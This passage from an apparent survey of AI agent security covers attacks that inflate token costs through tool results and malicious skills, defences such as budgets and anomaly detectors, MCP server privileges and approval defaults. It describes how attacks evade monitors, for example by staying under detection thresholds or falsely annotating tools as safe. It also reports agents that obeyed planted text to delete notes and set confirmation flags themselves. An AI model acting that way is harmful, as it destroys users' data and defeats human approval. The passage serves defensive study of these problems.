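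On one benchmark, the attack raised Mistral Large's average output from 87 to 57,255 tokens per query, a 658-fold increase and the largest in the study. Seed-32B had the smallest increase, 66-fold, because its ordinary answers were already longer, but its output under attack was even larger, at 85,037 tokens. Zhou and colleagues measure cost in output tokens, not dollars. The attack also raised energy use by a factor of 100 to 560 and roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machine.

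Depending on the model and benchmark, 76 to 96 percent of attacked queries went through the long chain and still ended correctly. The researchers tested whether automated monitors would detect the attack, but not whether people would notice it. When prompted to check its own behaviour, the model flagged fewer than 3 percent of attacked runs. Two safety classifiers that read the whole record also flagged fewer than 3 percent. Such classifiers look for harmful content, which a tedious but correct procedure doesn't contain.

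Limits on tokens or tool calls per session bounded resource use, as intended, but most attacks still succeeded by using up whatever the limit allowed.

### Paying for the same result again

A long tool result also adds to the input of later calls, since the model rereads its context each time. Suppose an agent makes N model calls, starts with P tokens of context, and receives a tool result of T tokens after each call except the last. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input, leaving out other growth, as

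N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2.

With 20 model calls and a starting context of 3,000 tokens, the size and timing of the results make a large difference:

| Tool results | Total input tokens |
|---|---|
| All have 500 tokens | 155,000 |
| The last has 20,000, the others 500 | 174,500 |
| The first has 20,000, the others 500 | 525,500 |
| All have 20,000 | 3,860,000 |

The model reads the first result 19 times and the last one once. A tool can therefore more than triple the total input by returning one oversized result early in a run.

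Many providers charge less for context they have recently processed. If rereading costs a tenth of the normal price, 19 readings cost as much as 2.8 full-price ones. But the discount depends on the provider. In one of the paper's tests, caching halved the cost of sessions on Mistral's service but saved only 0.9 percent on Groq's. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) cites a measurement in which cached text still accounted for about 59.5 percent of an agent's estimated cost.

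Zhang and colleagues measured attacks of this kind in 243 runs with six model families, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They could price 69 of the attacked sessions, which had a median cost of 72 cents and a maximum of $3.40. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost 2.5 cents. They did not test whether users would notice the attacks, but the malicious results had the expected format and stayed on topic.

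The paper also reports a 14,293-fold increase, measured as a session's total input divided by the input of its first call. This ratio is also high in ordinary sessions (209 in one GPT-4o session), so the dollar figures are a better measure of the harm.

Much of the harm depends on prolonging the chain of tool calls. All nine Llama runs under the simplest attack ended within two turns, and their median ratio of total input to first-call input was slightly lower than in ordinary sessions. In a separate comparison on two other models, where attacked and ordinary sessions both made four tool calls, the simplest attack raised the cost by only 25 to 31 percent.

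Deleting old results would stop the repeated charges, but the agent may still need those results. When the host deleted them, agents on each of two services completed two of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When ordinary code replaced the results with short summaries, the agents completed 10 on one service and 11 on the other. In a separate set of tasks, keeping the full text cost 21 to 36 percent more than deleting or summarising it.

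### Costs and visibility in a deployed agent

*Clawdrain* (Dong et al., 2026) tested a similar attack in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users extend with skills, which are packages of written instructions and code. A malicious skill made the agent complete several rounds of pointless verification before returning the requested information. The table shows the cost per request at the attack's strongest setting.

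| Model | Ordinary request | With the malicious skill | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 times |

The Claude run would have cost its user a dollar, and it failed to return the information. These amounts use list prices without the discount for cached text. About 95 percent of the Claude run's input was cached, so the actual bill would have been lower.

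Across all settings, input tokens rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4. The increases are much smaller than in *Beyond Max Tokens*, partly because an ordinary OpenClaw request already uses 13,000 to 61,000 tokens for instructions, tool descriptions and other context. The models also wrote short scripts to produce the long text that the skill required, so none generated more than 5,333 tokens in these runs. The ratios are approximate because the baseline was a comparable ordinary request, not the identical task.

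In one Gemini run, Dong and colleagues found that the attack added nine model calls, six tool calls and 56 seconds. They did not test whether users would notice this extra activity. That depends on the interface. A chat window that displays every tool call would reveal the repetition. A terminal that shows only brief progress messages could hide it, and a scheduled job might show nothing until somebody checked the logs or the bill.

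### An agent that keeps checking

Many business services charge customers a fixed subscription and pay for the agent's model calls themselves. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who wants to run up the service's costs. The customer adds a tool that truthfully reports whether a background job has finished, and asks the agent to confirm that it has. If new activity keeps the job unfinished, the agent may keep checking long after it has done the real work.

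The researchers tested Qwen3.8-27B, Nemotron 3 Super, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on selected tasks. Depending on the test, the baseline was either the original task alone or the same tool and request with the background job already finished. On a task that required creating a chat channel and posting a message, Qwen's tool calls rose 40-fold, from five to the test's limit of 200, and might have risen further with a higher limit. The largest increase was in Sonnet 5's requests to a set of simulated everyday apps, which rose from 29 to a median of 2,722.5, or about 94 times as many. On another benchmark, no model's calls reached twice the baseline.

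These are mostly the stronger cases, and for several of them Yu and colleagues report the highest count they recorded under attack. A comparison on two tasks with Qwen and Sonnet 5 included every attacked run. Total tokens rose by a median factor of 8.7 when the context was counted at every call, but by an estimated factor of 1.6 when it was counted once, at its largest. The increase in cost would depend on how much of the context the provider cached.

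Every attacked run passed the checks for the original task, although those checks did not cover the request to confirm the background job. Five scanners for malicious tools flagged none of the 22 tools they examined. Each tool worked as described and finished promptly, so the scanners had little to find. The service could still detect the repeated calls in its own logs.

An honest customer might also ask an agent to wait for something that never finishes, so limiting repeated checks is more useful than judging the customer's intentions. The wording of the condition can also affect whether the agent stops. In a version of the channel task, the agent reached its limit of 40 model calls while new updates kept arriving. When the tool checked only whether the updates present at the first check had gone through, the agent stopped normally after 22 tool calls.

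### Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete defence in this group. It is for organisations that run agents on known kinds of task, such as changing a customer's flight and then refunding the difference.

Before the run, the host turns the task into a fixed graph of steps, each with a list of permitted tools, a test for completion and its own token budget. The agent may plan freely within a step but cannot add steps or otherwise change the graph. The host starts the refund step only after confirming in the airline's records that the flight has changed; a tool result reporting completion is not enough. The host also replaces a finished step's conversation with a short factual summary for the next step, so a huge result in one step does not increase token use in the next.

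Each step receives one budget, which the host calibrates on ordinary runs. Each model call needs a reservation, as in the systems described earlier. If cⱼ is the actual use of call j and qⱼ is its reservation, a completed step therefore needed an initial budget of

maxⱼ (c₁ + … + cⱼ₋₁ + qⱼ).

Suppose the first call reserves 20,000 tokens and uses 5,000, and the second reserves 22,000 and uses 7,000. The step uses 12,000 tokens but needs a budget of 27,000: the 5,000 used by the first call plus the 22,000 reserved for the second.

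For each domain, the host measures the resource use of the most demanding step in each training task and takes the 95th percentile. It then adjusts the result using its prediction errors on held-out tasks and adds 2 percent. Every step in that domain gets this budget, or a larger one if its first call needs a larger reservation. A retry, a restart or a new plan does not renew the budget.

All model and tool calls go through a gateway that makes the reservations and records actual use. The gateway also limits the size of tool results, the duration of calls and the number of calls in a run. The host freezes the step when the gateway detects identical calls, repeated errors or a lack of progress beyond set thresholds.

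A frozen step may continue only with tokens from a recovery pool, which holds 10 percent of the run's total budget. All steps share the pool and a maximum of three recovery attempts, and nothing can refill either during the run. For each attempt, the host builds a new context from verified records, without the suspicious results. An attacker who keeps causing failures can therefore use up the pool but cannot obtain a new budget.

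Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested the system on 127 customer-service tasks. The comparison agent had the same task graph but no budgets, gateway or recovery. On normal tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, both completed 76 percent, and the system used 0.2 percent more tokens. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the system completed 86 percent, compared with 83 percent for the comparison agent, and used 1.4 percent fewer tokens. The table shows Qwen's results at the highest strength of each attack.

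| Attack | Tokens per task, comparison agent | Tokens per task, Bounded Autonomy | Change in task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra text after up to four tool calls | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The defence reduced token use most against the very large result, and the reduction was similar for DeepSeek. Against repeated extra text, it cut token use by 22.5 percent, but Qwen completed only 43 percent of tasks instead of 57 percent. An attacker who mainly wants to stop the work may consider that drop in completed tasks a success.

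Recovery is essential to the design. Averaged over all strengths, Qwen completed 55 to 64 percent of attacked tasks with recovery and only 21 to 31 percent without it. The researchers did not remove the other parts one at a time, so a simple limit on the size of tool results might have achieved much of the 77 percent saving against the very large result.

The attacks also did not adapt to the defence. Because a step's budget reflects the most demanding steps in its domain, an attacker who knew this could waste the spare tokens in an easy step without exceeding any limit.

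The bound on total tokens depends on honest metering, meaning that no call uses more than its reservation. Khan found that hidden reasoning tokens can break this condition. If a call exceeds its reservation, the gateway ends the run, but the extra tokens have already been used. The bound also requires that the agent cannot bypass the gateway, for example by running a shell command that calls another model through a separate account.

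The host also needs a reliable way to check that each step is complete. It can check a changed booking against the airline's database, but it has no record that would show whether Alex's assistant has dealt adequately with every open issue. Somebody would have to devise a test for such open-ended work, and a poor test could block good work or release the next budget too soon.

### Choosing a cap or an alarm

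Any cap has to allow for ordinary variation in token use, which is large. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 programming tasks. For the same model and task, the highest-usage run typically used about twice as many tokens as the lowest, and the gap could reach 30 times. The models' predictions of their own use, made before starting, were poor and tended to be too low. An increase of 2.9 times, like DeepSeek's in *Clawdrain*, could therefore be mistaken for ordinary variation.

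However, when Bai and colleagues compared runs of the same task, accuracy peaked at intermediate cost, and agents in the expensive runs more often viewed and edited the same files again. A cap that stops only the costliest runs may therefore lose fewer completed tasks than the variation suggests.

A fixed cap that is too low can interrupt legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of five consecutive tool turns, and it interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. In another test, an agent with a cap of 10 cents finished 13 of 24 workflows. It finished 22 when the host raised the cap to 13 and then 16 cents after verifying progress. This result favours tying the budget to progress, but the second policy allowed up to 60 percent more spending, and the researchers did not test a fixed cap of 16 cents.

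The order of the runs also mattered. With the 10-cent cap, the agent finished four of the 12 workflows that it ran under the cap first, and nine of the 12 that it had already run under the other policy. The later runs could benefit from cached text, so the same cap paid for more work.

*Bounded Autonomy* calibrates its budgets on ordinary runs instead of guessing them, and it did not reduce overall completion on normal tasks. Each combination of model and domain needs its own set of runs, and a new model or a changed set of tools would require another calibration. The calibration formula requires at least 19 training tasks, but the smallest of the five domains had only three, and the paper does not explain how it set that domain's budget.

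Anomaly detection looks for unusual behaviour instead of limiting total resource use. The detector in *Persistent Billable State* stops a run when the context suddenly grows by more than 10,000 tokens, or by a smaller amount that is large compared with the first prompt. It raised two false alarms in 1,050 ordinary runs, which averaged only about three turns, and interrupted none of the 60 longer workflows.

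A version adjusted to remove the two false alarms stopped six recorded attacks after an average of 5 percent of their total resource use. A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens also stopped all six without a false alarm, but later, after an average of 26 percent.

An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. One constructed attack added 9,999 tokens per turn, and only the token and spending limits caught it. The attack in *OverServe* would probably also escape this detector, since each status report is short. Bounded Autonomy's check for repeated identical calls is better suited to catching the *OverServe* attack, but it could also stop an agent that has a good reason to wait.

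Adding a growth detector to a system that already has caps can save little money. Zhang and colleagues replayed one recorded attack of each of six types with and without the detector. Five of the attacks cost 1 to 2 cents before the system stopped them with the detector, compared with 10 to 15 cents with caps alone. The detector made no difference to the sixth. An operator who already has sensible caps therefore saves roughly 8 to 13 cents on most of these attacks by adding the detector. An operator who relies on the detector alone has no upper limit on the cost of attacks that stay below its threshold.

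## Deployed tools, products and recorded failures

Every limit described so far depends on facts from outside the model, such as what a tool can do, who may read a document and what a call will cost. In most of the experiments, researchers supplied these facts. In daily use, the facts have to come from the developers of tens of thousands of MCP servers and from the host applications that connect to those servers.

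### What servers can reach

An MCP server that runs on the user's own machine usually inherits the user's rights there. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, examined how much of that authority server code might use. They searched the source code of 2,562 applications listed on the directory MCP Market for known functions that reach outside the program. They found network functions in 1,438 servers (56 percent) and system functions, such as those that start other programs, in 1,237 (48 percent). They also found file functions in 613 and memory functions in 25.

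This kind of search shows that the code contains a function, but not whether any tool call reaches it or whether the job requires it. The counts therefore don't measure excess privilege. A weather server, for example, has to use the network.

Li and colleagues also conclude that unpopular servers are riskier, because projects with at most ten stars on GitHub account for 1,837 "API calls", far more than any other group. But the totals for all the groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, so the table must count servers instead of calls. Dividing by the size of each group reverses the conclusion:

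| GitHub stars | Servers | With system functions | With file functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 68% | 52% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 91% | 62% |
| More than 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 90% |

Popular projects may simply contain more code. Either way, a high star count is no sign that a server needs little privilege.

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, built an audit tool that can either search Python code and tool descriptions for risky patterns or run a server in a sandbox, send it hostile inputs and record what it does to the operating system. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the pattern search flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, while the sandbox flagged all nine.

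Five of the JavaScript servers in that last test received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to prompt injection. The sandbox may therefore have recorded behaviour common to all of them instead of the flaws. The test included no harmless servers, so it provides no false-alarm rate. The tool also reports only what a server can do, so an operator still has to decide which capabilities are excessive.

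### When the description is wrong

An operator might use a tool's description to make that decision, and a model has little else to go on when it chooses a tool. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code. In their definition, a tool is inconsistent if

F_claim ≠ F_act or E_act ⊄ E_claim.

F is the tool's function and E is its effects on its surroundings, first as described and then as implemented. The condition on effects resembles MCPShield's privilege inequality, but uses the tool's description instead of its declared permissions.

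The researchers extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. For each tool, a program collected the code that handles a call, including helper functions up to three levels down. The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether each tool's description and code were consistent, and separately whether they were inconsistent. If the two answers conflicted, the model received both arguments and made a final decision.

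The method flagged 1,907 (11.2 percent) of the 17,030 tools that had a usable description. Another 2,170 tools had no description. The most common fault, found in 35 percent of the flagged tools, was a description that listed features the code lacked. About a quarter of the flagged tools had undeclared side effects, which matter more for security.

Some of the examples would defeat a monitor that trusted the tool's description. One tool was described as converting local PDF files but uploaded them to an outside service, so a data-flow check based on that description would have treated a confidential file as staying on the machine. A trading tool was described as asking for confirmation before submitting an order but submitted it without asking.

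Shi and colleagues checked 400 results by hand, half of them flagged and half not, and report that the method finds 97 percent of inconsistent tools. That figure depends on the even split. Five of the 200 unflagged tools were inconsistent, and if the same rate holds for all 15,123 unflagged tools, the method missed about 380. It would then have found roughly 83 percent of the inconsistent tools, and the true share of such tools would be nearer 13 percent than 11. The method also can't detect behaviour that depends on an outside service or on settings chosen later, because it never runs the code.

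### Exposed servers and unsafe flows

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested MCP servers that anyone can reach over the internet. In four rounds in July 2026, a scanner confirmed 640 servers, and a second program sent test attacks to 414 of them. After checking the results by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers. In one, a document-search tool passed the user's text straight into a database query, so a caller could rewrite the query.

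Padilla reports that 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8 percent) did not use OAuth, a standard way for a user to give a program limited access to an account. Some of these servers used fixed tokens or keys instead, so they were not open to everyone. Padilla also excluded servers that answered the first probe with an authentication error, which removed many of the better-protected ones. Only one round recorded whether servers let callers use tools without any credential, and 106 of 464 (23 percent) did.

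Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without requiring a login. The count relies on tool names and descriptions, which Shi and colleagues found to be wrong fairly often. Such a scan also misses servers that run only on a user's own machine, which may be the majority.

Of the 464 servers confirmed on July 21, 193 had disappeared three days later. A host that records approved servers by address may therefore have to assess the same code again when it reappears at a new address. Metere's signed clearance file would help only if the operator published it at each new address.

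Even a server that authenticates every caller can mishandle the data it receives. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, traced data through the source code of 15,452 servers without running them. They looked for two kinds of path:

- A caller's argument reaches a sensitive operation. In git-mcp-server, text meant for a git command could reach a function that runs shell commands.
- Outside content or internal secrets reach the tool's result. A server for managing Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, returned log text that could influence the agent's next call.

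The program finds where the server registers each tool, traces the tool's arguments through helper functions, and separately traces outside content to the tool's result. It found 30 of the 32 known vulnerabilities in a benchmark. In the large sample it flagged 424 servers, and manual review confirmed 118 unsafe paths in 87 of them.

Those 87 servers are under 0.6 percent of the sample, but that figure is only a lower bound on how common such flaws are. Servers register tools in many ways, and 32 of the 100 Python projects in a quick check fitted none of the three main patterns. Hou and colleagues also assume that the server's author is honest and leave out most login faults, so their count and Padilla's measure different problems.

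A server's author can usually fix the first kind of path by checking the argument. The second kind is sometimes unavoidable because a tool that fetches web pages has to return text written by strangers. The server can at most flag that text to the host as untrusted.

### Four hints

MCP gives servers a limited way to describe their tools. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, review these annotations, and their post on the Model Context Protocol blog gives the default for each:

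| Annotation | Meaning | Value if the server doesn't set it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool may destroy something | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool reaches outside systems | true |

By default, the protocol treats a tool without annotations as destructive and connected to the outside world. It also requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server.

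Many servers leave out tool annotations. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) took a random sample from the official MCP registry and found that 58.8 percent of 2,766 tools had none. Each server annotated either all its tools or none, so the choice seems to reflect a developer's habits more than the risk of a particular tool. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools and judged that only 7 percent of tool descriptions gave any security guidance.

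Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the registry and found that the annotations were widely used there. They argue that the hints are too coarse. For example, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros might book a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel, but it can't get a refund for the flight. If the agent had only the hint that a tool is destructive, it couldn't tell whether it could hold a flight without paying, or how much money it would get back by cancelling.

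The same problem affects payments whose outcome is unknown. A host can't learn from the annotations whether a server offers the receipts or retry keys described earlier. `idempotentHint` indicates only that repeating a call is harmless, which isn't true of an ordinary payment. Trofimov and Novikov list eight such failures and conclude that the annotations cannot fully express what a host would need to prevent any of them. The annotations also have no field for who may read a tool's results or what a call costs, so they provide almost none of the information needed for the data-flow and resource constraints.

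Authorisation is a separate part of the protocol, and Padilla notes that OAuth remains optional. The Model Context Protocol project lists stricter authorisation among the changes in its July 2026 release. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that servers validate each request independently because that version is stateless. This suits complete mediation. But stricter logins would not have stopped the GitHub attack, which used the user's own account.

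### Which products ask before a deletion

The MCP specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call, but it leaves the mechanism to servers and hosts. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of both.

For servers, the researchers sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry. Two language models independently classified 366 tools from those repositories, and a third settled disagreements. The models identified 269 of the tools as destructive. A separate check of 40 repositories showed that the program used to find destructive tools had missed most of them, so the researchers adjusted their estimates to include the missed tools. They estimate that 90 percent of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95 percent confidence interval 82 to 95 percent). Most of the rest have a step that the model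 can complete itself, for example by adding `confirm=true` to the call.

AI coding agents traced how 41 open-source host products handle an ordinary MCP call under default settings. Of these products, 25 were applications and 16 were kits for developers to build their own agents.

| Default behaviour | Products |
|---|---|
| Asks the user before ordinary calls | 7, including VS Code and Gemini CLI |
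| Decides from the tool's annotations | 1, Codex CLI |
| Lets a language model decide | 1, Qwen Code |
| No approval step | 32, including all 16 kits |

These defaults are the closest thing most products have to a tool policy. Codex CLI doesn't ask for approval to use a tool if its annotations mark it as non-destructive and either read-only or not connected to outside systems. A server could therefore avoid the approval prompt by falsely annotating its tools as safe.

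Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool with each of the 25 applications and found that 60.7 percent of the pairs had no enforced approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the figure to 47.5 percent, almost exactly what it would be if all seven required approval before such calls. For these seven, however, the researchers relied on documentation instead of code.

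Servers and clients often rely on each other to confirm tool calls. One mapping server skips its own confirmation, according to its instructions, "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Most of the development kits offer an approval option or a place to add one, but the application's developer has to turn it on.

The researchers also tested four kits with planted text that told the agent to delete an extra note. Of five low-cost models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never deleted it, and the other four did in 479 of 960 runs. Some runs used a server that required `confirm=true`, but this was not an effective safeguard because the models could set the flag themselves. Even when the planted text did not mention the flag, the models found it in the server's instructions and completed 127 of 169 attempted deletions.

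If every application asked for approval of every tool not annotated as safe, the unapproved share of pairs would fall to 5.4 percent. The remaining pairs would involve destructive tools annotated as harmless. Applications would also ask about 82.6 percent of the harmless tools that the search had flagged as possibly destructive, up from 32.5 percent. All these figures weight applications equally, regardless of how many people use them, and describe default settings, which users and operators can change.

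### Labels in Microsoft's and GitHub's software

Unlike an approval prompt, the data-flow constraint requires knowing where data came from. Microsoft and GitHub have released experimental software that supplies some of this information. If the host requests labels, GitHub's MCP server marks files and issues from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories "private" and "trusted".

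Those labels are enough to block the attack on Alex's repository, but they are coarse. Two private repositories with different members get the same label, so the label alone can't show when code moves from one group of readers to another. An issue that an outside contractor files in a private repository also counts as trusted.

Microsoft's policy for sending chat messages uses lists of readers, which are more precise. The chat server can advertise the policy along with the tool, and the policy engine evaluates it before each message:

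1. If the context contains nothing untrusted, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, fetch the list of people in the channel and remove everyone who may read the message's content. If nobody is left, allow the message.
3. If somebody is left, ask the user and name the people who would gain access.

In Microsoft's example, an agent with an untrusted context tries to announce a product launch date in a channel, and only two people are allowed to read the text. If they are the channel's only members, the message goes out. If there is a third member, the user sees that person's ID and decides whether to send the message. The policy's last rule denies the message, but it can apply only if an earlier step gives no answer, for example because the member list is unavailable.

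The first step is a form of robust declassification, so it doesn't guard against the model's own mistakes. The second step needs current data, because someone could join the channel after the check but before the message is sent.

Coverage is narrow so far. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, keeps a label for the whole context and enforces policies for selected tools on GitHub's MCP server, but only if users switch the feature on. It doesn't enforce them for the server's remaining tools or for other MCP servers, so data can leak through any uncovered tool that can send it.

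The Microsoft Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, includes a more general module that developers can turn on. It handles untrusted results as FIDES does. When a call breaks a policy, the module blocks it or asks a person whether to allow it, depending on the developer's settings. The developer also lists which tools may run in an untrusted context, so a mistake in that list weakens the protection.

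Microsoft offers a gateway that adds labels for servers that supply none. Someone has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy. A host could instead use the tools' annotations. It could always allow a read-only tool with no outside connections, allow one with outside connections only if its arguments are public, and ask the user about destructive tools.

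This fallback requires much less work, but it depends on annotations that may be missing or wrong. Under the protocol's defaults, it would require approval for every tool without annotations, which is more than half of the random registry sample. It would also allow the PDF converter to upload a confidential file if the server had annotated the tool as read-only and local.

### Sixty-three budget overruns

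Labels do not limit spending, and information about failed spending limits is scattered across bug reports. Khan collected 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026. Khan started with agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, kept those that offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway spending, and searched their issue trackers for terms such as "infinite loop" and "token limit". Of 167 candidates, 110 met the criteria: the 63 overruns, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken safeguard, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases.

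Khan's catalogue shows that overruns recur in 21 independently developed projects, but it can't show what share of agents overspend, because Khan chose the projects partly for having such problems. It also omits closed-source products and failures that nobody reported publicly. In a second sample of 20 projects, chosen only by popularity, 12 had at least one relevant report, although a single person coded the data. That share is weak evidence of how often the projects' users overspend.

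Khan's examples include a Claude Code user who spent $235 in four days while the program repeatedly tried to shorten its own context. A user of another project reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. In a third case, a component that recorded an agent's activity sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call.

Two people independently classified the reports as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, statements by maintainers or feature requests. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This agreement doesn't directly support the figure of 63 overruns, which comes from a separate grouping that readers can't reconstruct from the published labels.

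Agreement on causes was only moderate (0.44). The counts below cover all 110 entries, including those that are not overruns, and show only roughly which causes are common.

| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that the user or program cannot see | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing stored data | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Parallel sub-agents | 11 |
| Cost settings silently ignored | 6 |
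| Images and other media | 6 |

Khan notes that maintainers often fixed reported bugs within days, and that no overrun in the catalogue was stopped before a user had paid for it. The speed of the fixes is informative, but the second finding is to be expected, because a catalogue of overruns could hardly include one that a working limit had prevented.

Some existing limits don't keep agents within budget. Khan tested five common setups on a task that kept retrying, with a budget of 2 cents, and all five overspent in every one of 30 runs. Three of them, built with LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited the number of steps instead of the cost. The other two tracked cost but checked it only after each call. Khan's own program, which reserves the money before each call, never overspent. The runs were nearly identical, so the test shows how the designs work but is weak evidence of how often they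 would fail on other tasks.

### Three sub-agents with one budget

Khan examined the parallel sub-agent problem in a separate experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5. Three sub-agents each had one call to make. Each call cost 0.023 cents, and the careful designs reserved 0.031 cents per call. Khan ran each arrangement 30 times.

| Arrangement | Budget | Calls made per run | Units spent per run | Runs over budget |
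|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Budget divided in three | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget divided in three | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 |

Without a lock, the sub-agents overspent because of the race described earlier. With a lock, one sub-agent reserved 31 of the 60 units, and the remaining 29 were too few for another reservation. Dividing the 60 units gave each sub-agent 20, so none could make a call. The last row shows that sub-agents can also make calls under a divided budget, but it doesn't test safety, because three calls cost 69 units and even the unlocked counter would have stayed under 100.

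Avoiding an overrun therefore solves only part of the problem. If the sub-agents had taken turns and returned their unused units, the same 60 units would have covered two calls, because 37 would have remained after the first, enough for another reservation of 31.

The divided budgets rely on the Rust programming language, whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Khan defines a budget as a value that code may not copy. Dividing it uses up the original and produces smaller budgets that add up to the same total. If a programmer gives one budget to two sub-agents, or uses the original after dividing it, the compiler rejects the program. Khan translated the faulty unlocked pattern into Rust in three ways, and none compiled.

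These ownership types prevent a programming mistake, but they don't ensure that a reservation is large enough. They also work only inside one program, so they cannot coordinate agents on several machines. For a single agent, a four-line counter in Python worked equally well. A shared counter with a lock prevented overruns in both languages, as long as the programmer remembered the lock.

None of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust, so Khan added the budgets to Rig, an agent framework that does. With a limit of 5 cents, the agent completed 22 of 40 tasks and spent 4.04 cents before the program refused the rest. Reservations averaged more than five times the actual cost. The unspent money would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost of those completed.

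## People who write the rules and approve the exceptions

Khan's program could limit an agent to 5 cents, but a person had to choose that figure. People also have to decide what a task requires, which data are private and when an exception is reasonable. They make some of these decisions before a run, by writing rules, and others during it, by answering permission prompts.

### Rules from a hazard analysis

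*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the rules from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Safety engineers in aviation use this method to find accidents that arise from interactions between parts, even when each part works correctly. In the paper's example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar, and the user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease overlaps with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works as designed.

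To prevent this, the developer would go through six steps:

1. List the people the agent affects, here the user and the other people invited to the meeting.
2. List what they value, such as the user's privacy and the others' need for prompt notice.
3. Turn each value into a possible loss, such as a leak of private information.
4. Find the behaviour that could cause the loss, such as an email that includes the title of the appointment.
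5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
6. Rewrite the requirements as conditions on tool calls.

For the calendar agent, this produces a data-flow rule that no email may contain data its recipient should not see, and an ordering rule that the agent must send each attendee one email immediately after every change to an event. The developer then decides which flows to block, which to require, which to allow without asking and which to refer to the user.

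A monitor can apply such rules only if it has labels. Doshi and colleagues would require MCP servers to label each tool with what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A server could also use the label "unsure", which would trigger a question to the user. MCP's current hints are optional and often missing.

The two calendar rules can conflict. To find a scheduling clash, the agent has to list the user's events, and anything it writes afterwards may draw on a private one. The strictest policy in the paper blocks all email after the listing, including the required notices. Hiding unrelated events from the agent or using approved email templates would avoid this. The rule about order is also hard to enforce, because a monitor that can only refuse calls cannot make the agent send an email.

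Doshi and colleagues modeled the proposal in Alloy, a program that searches every run up to a fixed length. The search found leaks without the rules and none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. They did not test a working system, and they left the software that would intercept real calls to future work.

### Contracts written from the user's request

A hazard analysis suits an agent with one narrow job, but a general assistant gets a new job with every request. In *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a policy, called a contract, for each request. The model receives only the request and a fixed list of tools, and it finishes the contract before the agent reads any outside content, so that content cannot influence the contract.

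Suppose a user asks the agent to find a project's owner in a shared workspace and send that person a report. The contract has four parts:

| Part | What it fixes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| MAY | permitted tools, targets and number of calls | one email containing the report |
| MUST | required steps and their order | find the owner, then send |
| BIND | where each sensitive argument must come from | the recipient comes from the workspace search |
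| VERIFY | evidence that a step took place | the email tool reports success with that recipient |

Ordinary code checks that the contract is consistent, then compares each proposed call with it. Outside data may fill a gap the user left, such as the owner's address, but cannot add a second email. If the agent proposes a permitted call but cannot show where an argument came from, the monitor reports what evidence is missing so that the agent can search again.

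The researchers compared TraceGrant with other defences on AgentDojo, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. All figures are percentages.

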